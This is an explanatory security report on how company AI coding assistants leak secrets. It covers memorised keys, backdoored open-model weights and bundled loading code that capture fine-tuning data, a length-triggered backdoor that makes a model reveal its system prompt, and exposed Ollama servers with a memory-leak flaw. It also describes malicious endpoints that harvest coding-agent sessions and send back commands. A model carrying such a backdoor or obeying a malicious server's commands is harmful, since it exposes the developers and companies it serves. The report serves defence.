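In all these experiments, somebody was looking for secrets. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) distinguishes this malicious disclosure, in which an attacker uses partial knowledge of the training data, from unintentional disclosure, in which a user receives a secret without seeking it. An example of unintentional disclosure in a company would be a developer who asks for help with a script and finds a colleague's key in the answer.

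Researchers tested two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the model's training data. To measure unintentional disclosure, they gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics problems. To measure malicious disclosure, they took code from the training data, masked the email addresses, phone numbers and keys in it, and asked the models to fill them in.

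With ten attempts per prompt, unintentional disclosure fell from about 0.54% of prompts in the older release to 0.1% in the newer one, while malicious disclosure rose by 29%, to 2.41%. Ordinary problems produced some email addresses and phone numbers but no keys.

That is only mild reassurance for a company. The test problems included unit conversions and the properties of geometric shapes, which don't need a key. A developer who works on a company's payment service writes code much like the model's fine-tuning data, and may pause at the line where a key belongs. The assistant then receives almost the same prompt that an attacker would construct. An in-house assistant is therefore probably more likely than OLMo to disclose keys unintentionally, though nobody in these studies measured this.

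The OLMo results also show that cleaning the data does not protect the keys that remain. The newer training set had 65% fewer code snippets with keys, yet the newer model disclosed keys at a higher rate under the most effective type of prompt. Rabin and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of secrets is not enough to reduce exposure. However, each model was tested with prompts made from its own training data, so a higher rate among far fewer keys can still mean fewer leaked keys in total. Each group also had at most a few dozen successes, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

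### Scanning before training, revoking afterwards

A key that never enters the training data cannot come out of the fine-tuned weights, so the first safeguard is to scan for secrets before training. The scan has to cover the exact dataset that goes into the model. If that dataset comes from an older copy of the repository or includes the version history, a scan of the current repository misses keys that developers have deleted.

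Scanners mostly search for known formats. This suits keys with a fixed prefix and length, but passwords and many internal tokens have no standard format. According to DZone's *Secrets in Code Detection and Its Blind Spots*, scanners reduce false alarms by looking for telling words nearby or by contacting the service to see whether the key works.

Yang and colleagues found that existing tools worked poorly on code. In 1,000 files, the scanner TruffleHog flagged five database connection strings, none of which held a real password or a production address. Presidio, a Microsoft tool designed mainly for ordinary prose, flagged 38,230 items, but in every category except email addresses, fewer than 10% were correct. The researchers got better results by combining search patterns with a specialised detection model, then having a general language model judge each candidate in context. Reviewers checked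 a sample of the values that passed and agreed that at least 89% were sensitive. A company that copies this approach should run the judging model in-house, because otherwise it would send its suspected secrets to an outside provider.

Scanners that rely on character-level entropy have trouble separating keys from other random-looking strings, such as identifiers and encoded data. *Rare Not Random*, an essay on secret detection, proposes using byte-pair encoding to find strings that are rare in ordinary text and code. This may catch keys that entropy checks miss, but it could miss keys made of a few common tokens, because they would be harder to distinguish from ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found that models memorise these keys most easily. It is therefore safer to add the method to format searches than to use it instead of them.

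When the scan finds a secret, the team can replace it with a made-up value. Yang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, adding synthetic values in the same format so that the model learns those instead of any real ones the scan missed. Usernames and IP addresses deserve the same treatment as keys, because they leaked more often.

If a working secret got into the training data, the company should revoke it, even if the file has since been deleted from the repository, because deleting the file does not change the weights. A failed extraction test does not show that a key is safe either, since Zhao and colleagues recovered five to seven more keys per hundred than direct queries did. Revocation works whether or not the model has memorised the key, and it also protects against extraction from old copies of the weights that the company has lost track of. The company should also revoke any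 key that an employee accidentally published, because the base model may have learned it before the company downloaded the model.

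## Open models altered by their supplier to capture training data

In the experiments so far, the publisher of the base model was honest, and an attacker could recover only what ordinary training had left in the weights. A dishonest publisher can alter the model before the company downloads it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, changed a model's weights so that it would later repeat a company's training examples on request. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, changed the code that comes with the weights. In both cases, the company fine-tunes the model on its own machines and sends nothing out. The publisher then collects the data by sending requests to the fine-tuned model.

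### Weights trained to repeat queries

Companies often fine-tune a model on pairs of queries and responses. A software team's queries might include bug reports, questions about the repository and functions to review, so they can reveal a lot about how the company's systems work. Zhang and colleagues focused on queries because anyone who has them can get good responses from another strong model.

The supplier uses its own query-response pairs to train the model to answer a special request by copying a query from those pairs word for word. The request includes the query's opening word, which lets the supplier target different queries. The supplier also trains the model to output that there is no match when no training query begins with that word, which reduces the number of invented answers. The supplier then publishes the model, and a company fine-tunes it on private pairs.

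After the company fine-tunes the model, the special request brings out the company's queries instead of the supplier's. The supplier trains the model to answer the request with whatever it currently predicts a user would type, and fine-tuning shifts those predictions towards the company's data. To check this for queries that begin with "Please", the researchers measured the KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's answers to the special request and the queries it had learned to predict. The divergence was 0.61 for an unaltered model and 0.11 for an altered one.

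They tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In place of private data, they used two public datasets of 5,000 samples each. Dolly contains general instructions, and Finance mixes financial questions with general ones. Fewer than 0.3% of these queries also appeared in the supplier's data. For comparison, they fine-tuned unaltered versions of the models and sent them the same special request.

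Each answer's score is a match ratio, 2|p| / (|x| + |r|), where |r| is the length of the answer, |x| is the length of the closest training query, and |p| is the length of the opening stretch they share. If both are 20 tokens long and share only their first 10, the ratio is 20/40, or 50%. The table shows average ratios when the supplier already knows a real opening word.

| Model | Dolly, unaltered | Dolly, altered | Finance, unaltered | Finance, altered |
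|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 23.7% | 47.6% |

A company that compared an altered model with the original on standard tests would not have noticed the alteration. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both before and after it was altered.

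The averages include many failed attempts, and a supplier can ask the model again. In the best case, a supplier with no knowledge of the company's data recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. The researchers tried common opening words from public datasets, discarded those that seemed not to occur in the private data, and drew 2,000 answers for each of the rest. This required up to 100,000 answers for 50 opening words and up to 600,000 for 300, the most they tried. Fifty words were often enough to recover more than half of the queries.

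The highest figure, 94.9%, is for Qwen2.5 32B under ideal conditions, where the supplier knew every opening word and how many queries began with each, and drew 200 answers per training query, or a million in total. With 15,000 answers, the altered Qwen2.5 7B repeated 39.6% of the Dolly queries. The unaltered model repeated between 5% and 9%, depending on the test.

None of this data was a company's code. The researchers also report success on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but those figures are identical to the ones for Finance, which suggests a copying error. A separate test on MATH gave an average match of 50.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the method seems to work on specialised material. It would probably also work on bug reports and questions about a repository, since these are also queries in ordinary language.

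### Why the loss on queries matters

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. For a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the sum covers both the query and the answer, the model learns to write the company's queries as well as answer them. A team can instead mask the queries by leaving their tokens out of the sum. The model still receives each query as input but isn't trained to produce it.

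Zhang and colleagues tested masking with the altered Qwen2.5 7B on Dolly. The average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for an unaltered model trained without masking. They did not report whether masking affected the quality of the model's answers. A coding assistant has little need to write its users' questions, so any loss of quality may well be small.

This protection can depend on how a team stores its data. The researchers used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face. Its default settings at the time included the queries in the loss. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the current version masks the prompt if the dataset keeps prompts and completions in separate fields. For conversations and plain text, the loss still covers everything by default. Teams that train on conversations have to turn on a setting that limits the loss to the assistant's replies.

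Masking does not protect the responses, because the model has to learn them. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a supplier could train a model to repeat responses in the same way. Masking also does not help a team that trains on plain source files, which contain no separate query to mask, so every token counts towards the loss. The attack may work less well on such files because the special request asks for a user's query, but this is also untested.

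### Program code that searches for secrets

Running a model requires code that specifies how to combine its weights. Loading libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers include this code for established model designs. For new designs, publishers often supply it as Python files with the weights. If the user allows it, the library downloads these files and runs them with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

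Li and colleagues at Nanjing University hid their attack in such files. All the training data passes through the model's code, so the altered code can search it for strings that look like secrets. It then trains the model further on each string until the model has memorised it. It also attaches a label to each string, which the attacker can use to request the secret later, and a check code that shows whether the answer is correct. This avoids the two usual difficulties of extracting secrets, poor memorisation and invented answers. The altered code leaves the extra training out of the reported loss, so the training logs look almost normal.

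Cleaned public datasets contain few real secrets, so the researchers planted about 170 made-up ones in some 6,500 Python examples. These included OpenAI and Amazon keys, database connection strings and login tokens. After fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA, they recovered 98.4% of the secrets exactly, along with correct check codes. The rate was 99.1% for a set of emails and 100% for medical questions. For three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rate on the code data was between 98.8% and 100%. The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B solved 61.6% of coding problems, compared with 62.2% for one trained with unaltered code.

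The researchers also tried the altered-weights method on the planted secrets, and it recovered none. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Zhang's team had designed the method for whole queries in ordinary language. But the result suggests that altered weights are better suited to capturing descriptions of a company's systems, and altered code to capturing keys. A connection string can reveal both kinds of information, since it usually contains a hostname as well as a password.

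The success rates depend on how many secrets the data contains. In the main tests, secrets made up about 0.37% of all tokens. At 0.68%, the success rate fell to 67% for Llama 3.2 3B and 85% for the 8B model. Larger models can store more secrets, so this limit may matter less for the models that companies now use.

Planted secrets may also be easier to find than real ones. To check, the researchers ran the search on 18,302 real emails from the energy company Enron that they had not used to design it. The search found 96% of the credentials, but only about 27% of the strings it flagged were real credentials. This test covered only the search, not the memorisation, and nobody has repeated it on a company's code.

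### How many models need the publisher's code

Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require the publisher's own code. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share across the whole platform. Of about 2.1 million repositories, 36,697 (1.74%) contained such code. They found about 45,000 such repositories across five model-sharing platforms.

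The two figures are compatible. Most of the 2.1 million repositories are probably variants of a few standard designs, while popular new models are more likely to have a design that the libraries don't yet support. The figure of nearly half is more relevant to a team choosing a recent coding model, but it covers only 60 models, and a model may stop needing the publisher's code once the loading library supports its design.

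### Defences that the researchers tested

Differential privacy uses limits and random noise during training, and is meant to make the finished model nearly the same as it would be without any one training example. A number called ε sets how large the difference may be, and smaller values are stricter.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with the mathematics data. The average match dropped from 50.9% to about 1% at every setting from ε = 4 to ε = 100. But accuracy on a mathematics test also dropped, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about one and a half times as much memory and time. At ε = 100 the formal guarantee is too loose to be meaningful, so the noise and the limits on each example's influence apparently protect the data better in practice than the guarantee implies.

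Li and colleagues also found that differential privacy stopped their attack completely at ε = 4, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. Catal and colleagues, by contrast, saw no significant drop in coding scores, possibly because their tests measured general coding skill, which the base models already had. A company that fine-tunes a model on an unfamiliar codebase should expect a larger drop. Li and colleagues add that malicious code could switch differential privacy off, because both run in the same training program. Differential privacy is therefore more dependable against altered weights than against altered code.

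Teams can also probe a model by asking, in their own words, for the queries it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning, the altered model repeated 26.7% of the queries and the unaltered one 4.6%, a difference large enough to raise suspicion. They then altered the model again, this time using a meaningless string as the supplier's special request. The same probe recovered only 6.2% of the queries, while the supplier's string recovered 35.9%. Probing takes little effort and may catch a careless supplier, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

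As with StarCoder2, longer fine-tuning made the leak worse. Using LoRA, compressing the finished model, or adding safety examples to the training data made little difference.

Li and colleagues ran four automatic scanners on the altered code, and none raised an alert. They also had Gemini 3 Pro review the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither model identified the attack. However, the models were instructed to do a general safety review, with no mention of backdoors. In the one review the researchers reproduce, the model rated the code's unusual handling of gradients (the signals that determine how the weights change) as a high risk to data integrity. A developer who followed up that warning might have found the attack. Newer models, or the same models given a more specific question, might also do better.

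Filtering the answers was also unreliable. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, stopped 77% of the answers that contained a secret in plain form, but only 6% once the researchers disguised the secrets. A tool that removes odd words from requests left the attack's success rate at 99.9%, and an automated search failed to find the hidden request.

### Refusing the code, or pinning and reading it

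The attack by Li and colleagues can start only if the team runs the publisher's code. They recommend refusing that code. They did not test this defense in an experiment, but there is little need for one given how the attack works. Hugging Face's training library refuses bundled code by default, but some popular models won't load without it. Before allowing the code, a team can check whether its loading library or inference server has its own implementation of the model's design, or choose another model.

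Refusing to run a model's bundled code protects a team only if the library enforces the refusal. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's configuration file make the library download and run code from another repository, even if the user had refused bundled code. It affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had the optional kernels package. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the public learned of it on 4 June. Around that time, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs, though many of those machines will not have had kernels. A team should therefore keep the library up to date and first load any new model on a machine that holds no credentials.

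If a team does need the publisher's code, it can pin the exact version that the library may load, so that later changes don't arrive unnoticed. Pinning helps only if somebody reads the code, since otherwise the team may pin a malicious version. Code for a language model should mostly describe calculations. If it stores training inputs, builds extra training examples or alters gradients, the reviewer should find out why. Li and colleagues concede that tracing the data through the code by hand might expose their attack, but nobody has tested how often reviewers would succeed.

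Scanners can't replace this reading. When Siddiq and colleagues ran the scanner Bandit on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, 78% of its findings concerned assert statements, which are common in code and usually low-risk. A reviewer would have to get through many such warnings, and the Nanjing attack triggered no warnings.

Cutting the training machine off from the network does not stop this attack. It prevents malicious code from sending files out directly, but the secrets leave the machine inside the weights when the company deploys the model. Li and colleagues suggest stricter isolation of the model's code and monitoring how much each layer's weights change during training, but they tested neither.

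Removing secrets before training works against both attacks too, but it does not protect the descriptions of systems in the remaining text.

### Checking where a model came from

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways in which an altered model can reach a company without the original developer's involvement, and each calls for a different check:

- An attacker copies a well-known model, alters it and publishes it as an improved version. The team can avoid this by following the link from the developer's own website instead of searching the platform.
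- An attacker takes over the account of a trusted publisher and replaces the model there. Pinning protects a team that downloaded the model earlier, but not one that downloads it afterwards.
- An attacker changes the files on their way to the company or in a local cache. The team can detect this by comparing the files' checksums with values that the publisher has released separately.

Third-party copies of open models are common. In April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3, users created 4,898 Hugging Face repositories with custom code, the highest monthly total in the study by Siddiq and colleagues. They attribute the peak to compressed and adapted versions of the new models. A team that downloads one of these versions has to trust both the original developer and whoever made the copy.

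These checks establish who published a model, but Zhang's and Li's teams both assume that the publisher is the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore lists scans for anomalies and tests for triggers alongside provenance checks. Triggers are hard to test for if the tester does not know what to look for. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, so searching for a particular word or phrase would not have found it. The researchers trained the model to reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model. A company therefore cannot conclude that a model is safe because it has fine-tuned the model or because the model performs well on the company's own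 task.

### Reaching the fine-tuned model

Both attacks require the supplier to query the model after the company has fine-tuned it. Zhang's and Li's teams assume that the company offers the model as an online service, which is realistic for a customer chatbot but not for an internal coding assistant. To reach an internal assistant, the supplier needs a server exposed to the internet or a stolen employee account. Otherwise, the company would have to release the model as a product or as downloadable weights.

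The supplier also has to find out which companies use its model. Some companies name their base model publicly. To identify the others, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give a fixed reply to a nonsense message. After fine-tuning, the altered Qwen2.5 7B gave this reply 99 times out of 100 and the altered Llama 3.1 8B 81 times, while models without the added training never did. An attacker who found an exposed server could use such a test to check whether the model on it was built from the one they altered.

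The two attacks differ in how easily a company could notice them. The 100,000 or more requests behind Zhang's highest figures would stand out on most internal servers, and a limit on requests per user would slow the attack. Li and colleagues calculate that their method needs only about 880 requests to recover some 850 secrets. A dataset with 170 secrets would take around 200 requests, which a busy coding agent might send in a day. The number of requests alone would not reveal this attack, but they all have the same structure, so Li and colleagues suggest watching for that repetition.

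No real case of either attack is known. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would leave few traces. However, attackers can more easily use malicious code to send files directly from a machine with internet access, without waiting for the company to fine-tune and deploy anything. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found malicious models stealing credentials in this way.

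Pluto Security reports an example from 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before it was removed. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. Victims had to run a script themselves, and the download count does not show how many did. For most teams, this kind of direct theft is a more urgent reason to refuse bundled code than capture through fine-tuning, which matters most to teams that train on isolated machines and rely on that isolation to protect their data.

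## Ollama servers: how many are reachable and what one flaw exposed

An inference server that accepts requests from the whole internet gives a dishonest supplier an easy way to query an altered model. It also puts companies that have never fine-tuned a model at risk, because every prompt passes through the server's memory, along with any files an assistant attaches to it. In May 2026, the security company Cyera published a flaw in Ollama (CVE-2026-7482) that let strangers copy part of this memory without logging in. The flaw was in Ollama's own code, so it didn't matter which model a company ran.

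### How many servers strangers can reach

In the most detailed survey, published in January 2026, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were online at any one time. About 23,000 hosts (13%) each appeared more than 100 times, and together they accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once.

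The frequent hosts averaged about 240 observations each, which suggests that the scanners checked them almost daily. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days come to about 25,000 a day, so perhaps 25,000 servers were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the total.

Other counts from 2026 vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a figure for February. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates about 300,000 but does not explain where the number comes from. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that in September researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses at which AI software answers requests), including some running software other than Ollama. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, summarises the results of a scan for open servers by the security company Rapid7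 on 10 November.

| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Exposed Ollama servers | about 12,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Exposed Ollama servers, method not given | about 300,000 |
| Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints of several kinds | 36,769 |
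| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The fall from LeakIX's count to Rapid7's is weak evidence that operators have closed their servers. A survey that runs for months includes servers that a one-day scan would miss because they are switched off that day. It may also count the same machine more than once, since many home internet connections change their address from time to time. Scanners also differ in which addresses they try and which responses they accept.

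Cyera's estimate is 25 times LeakIX's count from three months earlier. Cyera's figure may include old sightings, as the SentinelLABS total does. The lower counts better indicate how many servers an attacker could have reached on a given day.

Few of these servers require a login. Mysterium VPN found HTTP authentication, the standard login check for web services, on only 2% of the endpoints it found. However, a server that lets strangers see its list of models may not have the spare memory or hardware to run one. Rapid7 read the lists but sent no prompts, so its count does not show how many servers would have answered.

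### Who owns them

None of these counts shows how many software companies have reachable servers. When SentinelLABS sorted its hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it sorted them into broader groups, 32% were at the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Depending on the method, between 16% and 19% of hosts could not be classified.

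LeakIX argues that the exposed servers are not hobby projects on home networks. Its stronger evidence for business use is that some of its 12,000 servers held proprietary fine-tuned models. Its hosting data is weaker evidence. About 4,100 of the servers were with its four most common hosting companies, AWS, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, but about two thirds were on other networks, and hobbyists rent cloud servers too. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack sampled 254 hosts in the European Union and found up to 30 with model formats that need data-centre hardware, though the most popular models in the sample were small ones that run on a laptop.

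The surveys also leave out servers that only machines on the company network can reach, which are the ones that matter most to many software teams. Anyone who has broken into a single laptop on that network can access an internal server that has no login, so the number of servers on the public internet is a poor measure of such a company's risk.

### What the "tools" label means

Nearly half of the surveyed hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS interprets one common version of this label as a sign of systems "wired to interface with external software, APIs, or file systems". If that were right, a stranger who reached the server could use those connections.

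The "tools" label more likely describes the model. Ollama lists capabilities for each model separately, and the survey's other entries include model abilities such as vision (22% of hosts) and "thinking", or step-by-step reasoning (26%). A model with the "tools" label can write a request to use a tool in a format that other software understands, but it does not have to be connected to anything.

The way coding agents work supports this reading. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) explains that the agent sends material from the developer's machine to the inference server. The server may respond with a request to read a file or run a command, which the agent then carries out on the developer's machine. The agent therefore normally has the tools and their credentials, and the inference server may have none.

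Signs that a server is used for document retrieval are similarly uncertain. SentinelLABS saw chat models installed next to embedding models, which turn text into numbers so software can search it by meaning. Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open servers in its data and suspects that many serve systems with internal documents. But the search index usually belongs to a separate program. A stranger can reach the documents only if that program is also exposed, or if the inference server has passages from them in memory.

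Even without exploiting a flaw, anyone who can reach an open server can list its models, and the names alone may identify a project or a customer. SentinelLABS could also read system prompts on some hosts through Ollama's normal interface, and found at least 201 hosts with prompts that removed a model's safety limits. On a company's server, the same interface might show a stranger the team's system prompts.

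### How a model file could copy the server's memory

Ollama lets users build a new model from a file they upload. The file contains tables of numbers, the model's weights, and a description of each table's dimensions. During the build, Ollama can convert the numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. The flaw was in this conversion, which Cyera describes in detail:

1. The attacker uploads a file that declares a much larger table than it contains.
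2. Ollama multiplies the declared dimensions to work out how many numbers to convert. A table of 3 × 3 × 3, for example, has 27. It does not check whether the file holds that many.
3. The conversion reads the real numbers and then continues into whatever comes next in the server's memory.
4. Ollama saves everything it has read as the weights of a new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's upload function to send this model to a server of their own.

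Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read past the end of its data. But Ollama's developers used Go's "unsafe" package for this conversion, and that package turns the protection off. Most conversions round the numbers, which would have garbled any text among them, but Cyera found one that preserves everything.

The attacker didn't need to log in or prompt the model. Unlike extraction from fine-tuned weights, the attack yielded exact copies of what people had recently sent, with no invented text to sort out. Companies that had never fine-tuned a model, or had removed every secret before doing so, were just as vulnerable.

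### What Cyera recovered

To demonstrate the flaw, Cyera set up a server where three users were chatting with Llama 3.1 from their own machines. The attacker's file declared a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them. The model Cyera got back contained users' prompts, system prompts belonging to other models, and environment variables from the machine running Ollama.

A million numbers of the type Cyera used take up two megabytes. The average context in the Pegatron deployment, about 73,000 tokens, would take up roughly 300 kilobytes as plain text, so one read of this size could in principle capture several complete requests from a coding agent. But much of a server's memory is not text, and the attacker gets whatever lies after the uploaded file. Cyera states that an attacker could obtain the whole memory of the Ollama process. It did not measure how long a prompt stays there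 after the user receives an answer, which would determine whether an attacker gets the last few minutes of work or the last few days.

Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and administrators often use them to store API keys and passwords. How many Ollama receives depends on the installation. On Windows, according to Ollama, the program inherits all user and system variables. A developer who keeps a cloud key in one of them has therefore put it in Ollama's memory without typing it into a prompt. On Linux, administrators usually run Ollama as a separate service with its own settings, which should contain fewer unrelated secrets. Scanning the repository would not find these keys, because they are not in the code.

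Coding agents put much more into this memory than people do. People using a chat window choose what to paste into it. But Cyera points out that when engineers connect Claude Code to Ollama, the output of every tool goes to the server. This can include source code, database rows, error messages with internal hostnames, and configuration files that the agent opened while looking for something else. One developer's session may contain both a database password and the code that shows what the database is for.

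Developers who see an access token in the settings for this connection might also reasonably think that the server checks it. Claude Code expects a token, so Ollama has users enter a placeholder, which its documentation marks as "required but ignored".

### Two months between the fix and the warning

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026 and asked for an acknowledgement on 13 February. Ollama acknowledged the flaw on 25 February and shared a proposed fix, which Cyera's researcher confirmed. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama released the fix the same day, in version 0.17.1.

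The flaw still had no CVE number. Ollama asked the researcher to apply for one. The researcher suggested publishing a security advisory on GitHub instead, which would be quicker, and warned that users would not see the update as urgent unless it was marked as a security fix. On 2 March, the researcher applied to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, but had received no decision by 26 April. Cyera then turned to Echo, a company also authorised to assign numbers. Echo assigned a number two days later, and the entry became public on 1 May, 65 days after the fix.

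During those 65 days, users who installed every update were protected without knowing it, but those who update only for security reasons didn't know they needed to. Many companies rely on scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE catalogue, and these scanners could not flag the flaw. Ollama's source code is public, so attackers could have worked out what the fix was for by studying the changes, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

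The delay probably affected shared servers more than laptops. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart it. On Linux, which most servers use, an administrator has to run the installer again. But on 10 May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because Ollama had not yet fixed separate flaws in the updater.

### Is Ollama open by default?

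Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, while SentinelLABS states that it accepts them only from the machine itself. A company looking for exposed servers would have to suspect every installation if Cyera were right, but if SentinelLABS is right, the company needs to find the machines on which a person or another program has changed the setting.

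Ollama's documentation gives the same default address as SentinelLABS, 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach. Ollama also confirms both companies' statement that the local interface does not require authentication.

Cyera may have been thinking of Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. Ollama's own Docker example makes the server's port available outside the container, and Cornelißen explains that Docker by default also makes such a port reachable from other machines. An administrator who copies the example and blocks the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, can still have an open server, because Docker routes the traffic around the firewall.

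Other software can also undo the safe default. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described how NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw exposed Ollama's interface in one of its Windows configurations. A malicious web page in the developer's browser could then reach the interface by DNS rebinding, in which the attacker redirects the page's own domain name to an address on the local network. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. This could happen even if the server never appeared in an internet scan.

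### Evidence of attacks

No known public report describes an attack that used CVE-2026-7482. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, however, because it takes only a few requests and the attacker can delete the new model afterwards. Strangers have certainly been using open Ollama servers.

In Rapid7's November scan, 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) had signs of outside access in their model lists. Cornelißen reports that 3,091 had entries that looked like markers, some with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address, which let whoever runs that address see that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections. Some markers dated from June, so the owners of those servers had apparently not checked their model lists for five months.

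The most worrying traces were on 55 servers, where model names contained encoded file paths. The paths led to password files, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings, and on ten servers to Ollama's private key. They show which files the attackers wanted, but not whether they obtained them. The method resembles attacks on an older flaw, CVE-2024-37032, which Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers were running, so its results neither confirm nor rule out attacks through the 2026 flaw.

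GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots (decoy servers) between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, the attackers abused the model-download function to make servers connect to machines they controlled. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found the same simple quiz question repeatedly in honeypot logs and concluded that the senders were looking for open models, mostly to use them for free.

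Attackers can combine free use of an exposed model with theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models. The agent uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

### What a coding agent sends to the wrong server

In late August 2026, a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, reported on a honeypot that posed as an Ollama server with a few ordinary models. His colleague Johannes Ullrich (2026) said in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* that people soon began connecting and asking for models the honeypot had never offered. Somebody had apparently found the server and advertised it to others as a way to use much better models, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus.

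One visitor to the honeypot was a real coding agent in the middle of a task. According to the summary in OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, its request contained the session history, file system output, its working directories and a list of the tools on the developer's machine. Agents send such material to whatever server they are connected to because the model needs it to continue the work, so the honeypot received it without exploiting any flaw.

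Security Arsenal says such a server also receives source code, credentials and internal hostnames. That is plausible for other sessions, but it goes beyond what the honeypot is known to have captured. The honeypot captured only one such session, so the experiment does not show how often this happens. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a similar case in which the victim was an attacker who accidentally sent a live session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through one of Zenity's monitoring servers. The session revealed a tool for finding exposed AI gateways and its results so far. In both cases, the data was exposed because of the server the agent was connected to, and a different model would not have prevented it.

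The operator of a malicious server can read what the agent sends and also reply with a command to run, because the agent treats the server's answer as the model's decision. If the developer has allowed the agent to act without asking, it will run the command with the developer's permissions. The SANS honeypot did not send back commands.

A company with its own server faces two dangers. A developer may connect an agent to an outside server, perhaps because the in-house model is slow or weak, and a copied configuration file would be enough to do this. Someone may also resell access to the company's server. Rapid7 found models with names such as gpt-4o and claude-3-opus on open servers, with a combined count of 1,190. Ollama can't run those proprietary models locally, so they were probably small models that someone had renamed. A company whose server is resold this way pays for strangers' work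 and ends up with their code and file listings in its server's memory.

The honeypot also suggests what CVE-2026-7482 could expose on a server that developers use for coding. Cyera's demonstration used chat messages, but an attacker who obtained a session like the one SANS captured would have learned how a project's files are arranged and which tools the agent could use on the developer's machine.

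### Securing the server

The first step is to update Ollama to version 0.17.1 or later, which compares the declared size of a table with the data the server has received. Teams that use Docker need to replace the container image, since updating the host does not change the copy of Ollama inside the container. Cyera advises companies that cannot update immediately to block outside access to the server's port.

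Ollama's local interface has no login, so another program has to authenticate users, usually a proxy that checks each request before passing it on. Ollama's documentation includes an example for the web server Nginx, but it only forwards requests. Cornelißen warns that administrators have to add the login themselves, both there and in the examples for the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. A proxy could also refuse requests to build or upload models, which developers don't need for chatting or writing code. That would have blocked this attack even from a stolen employee account.

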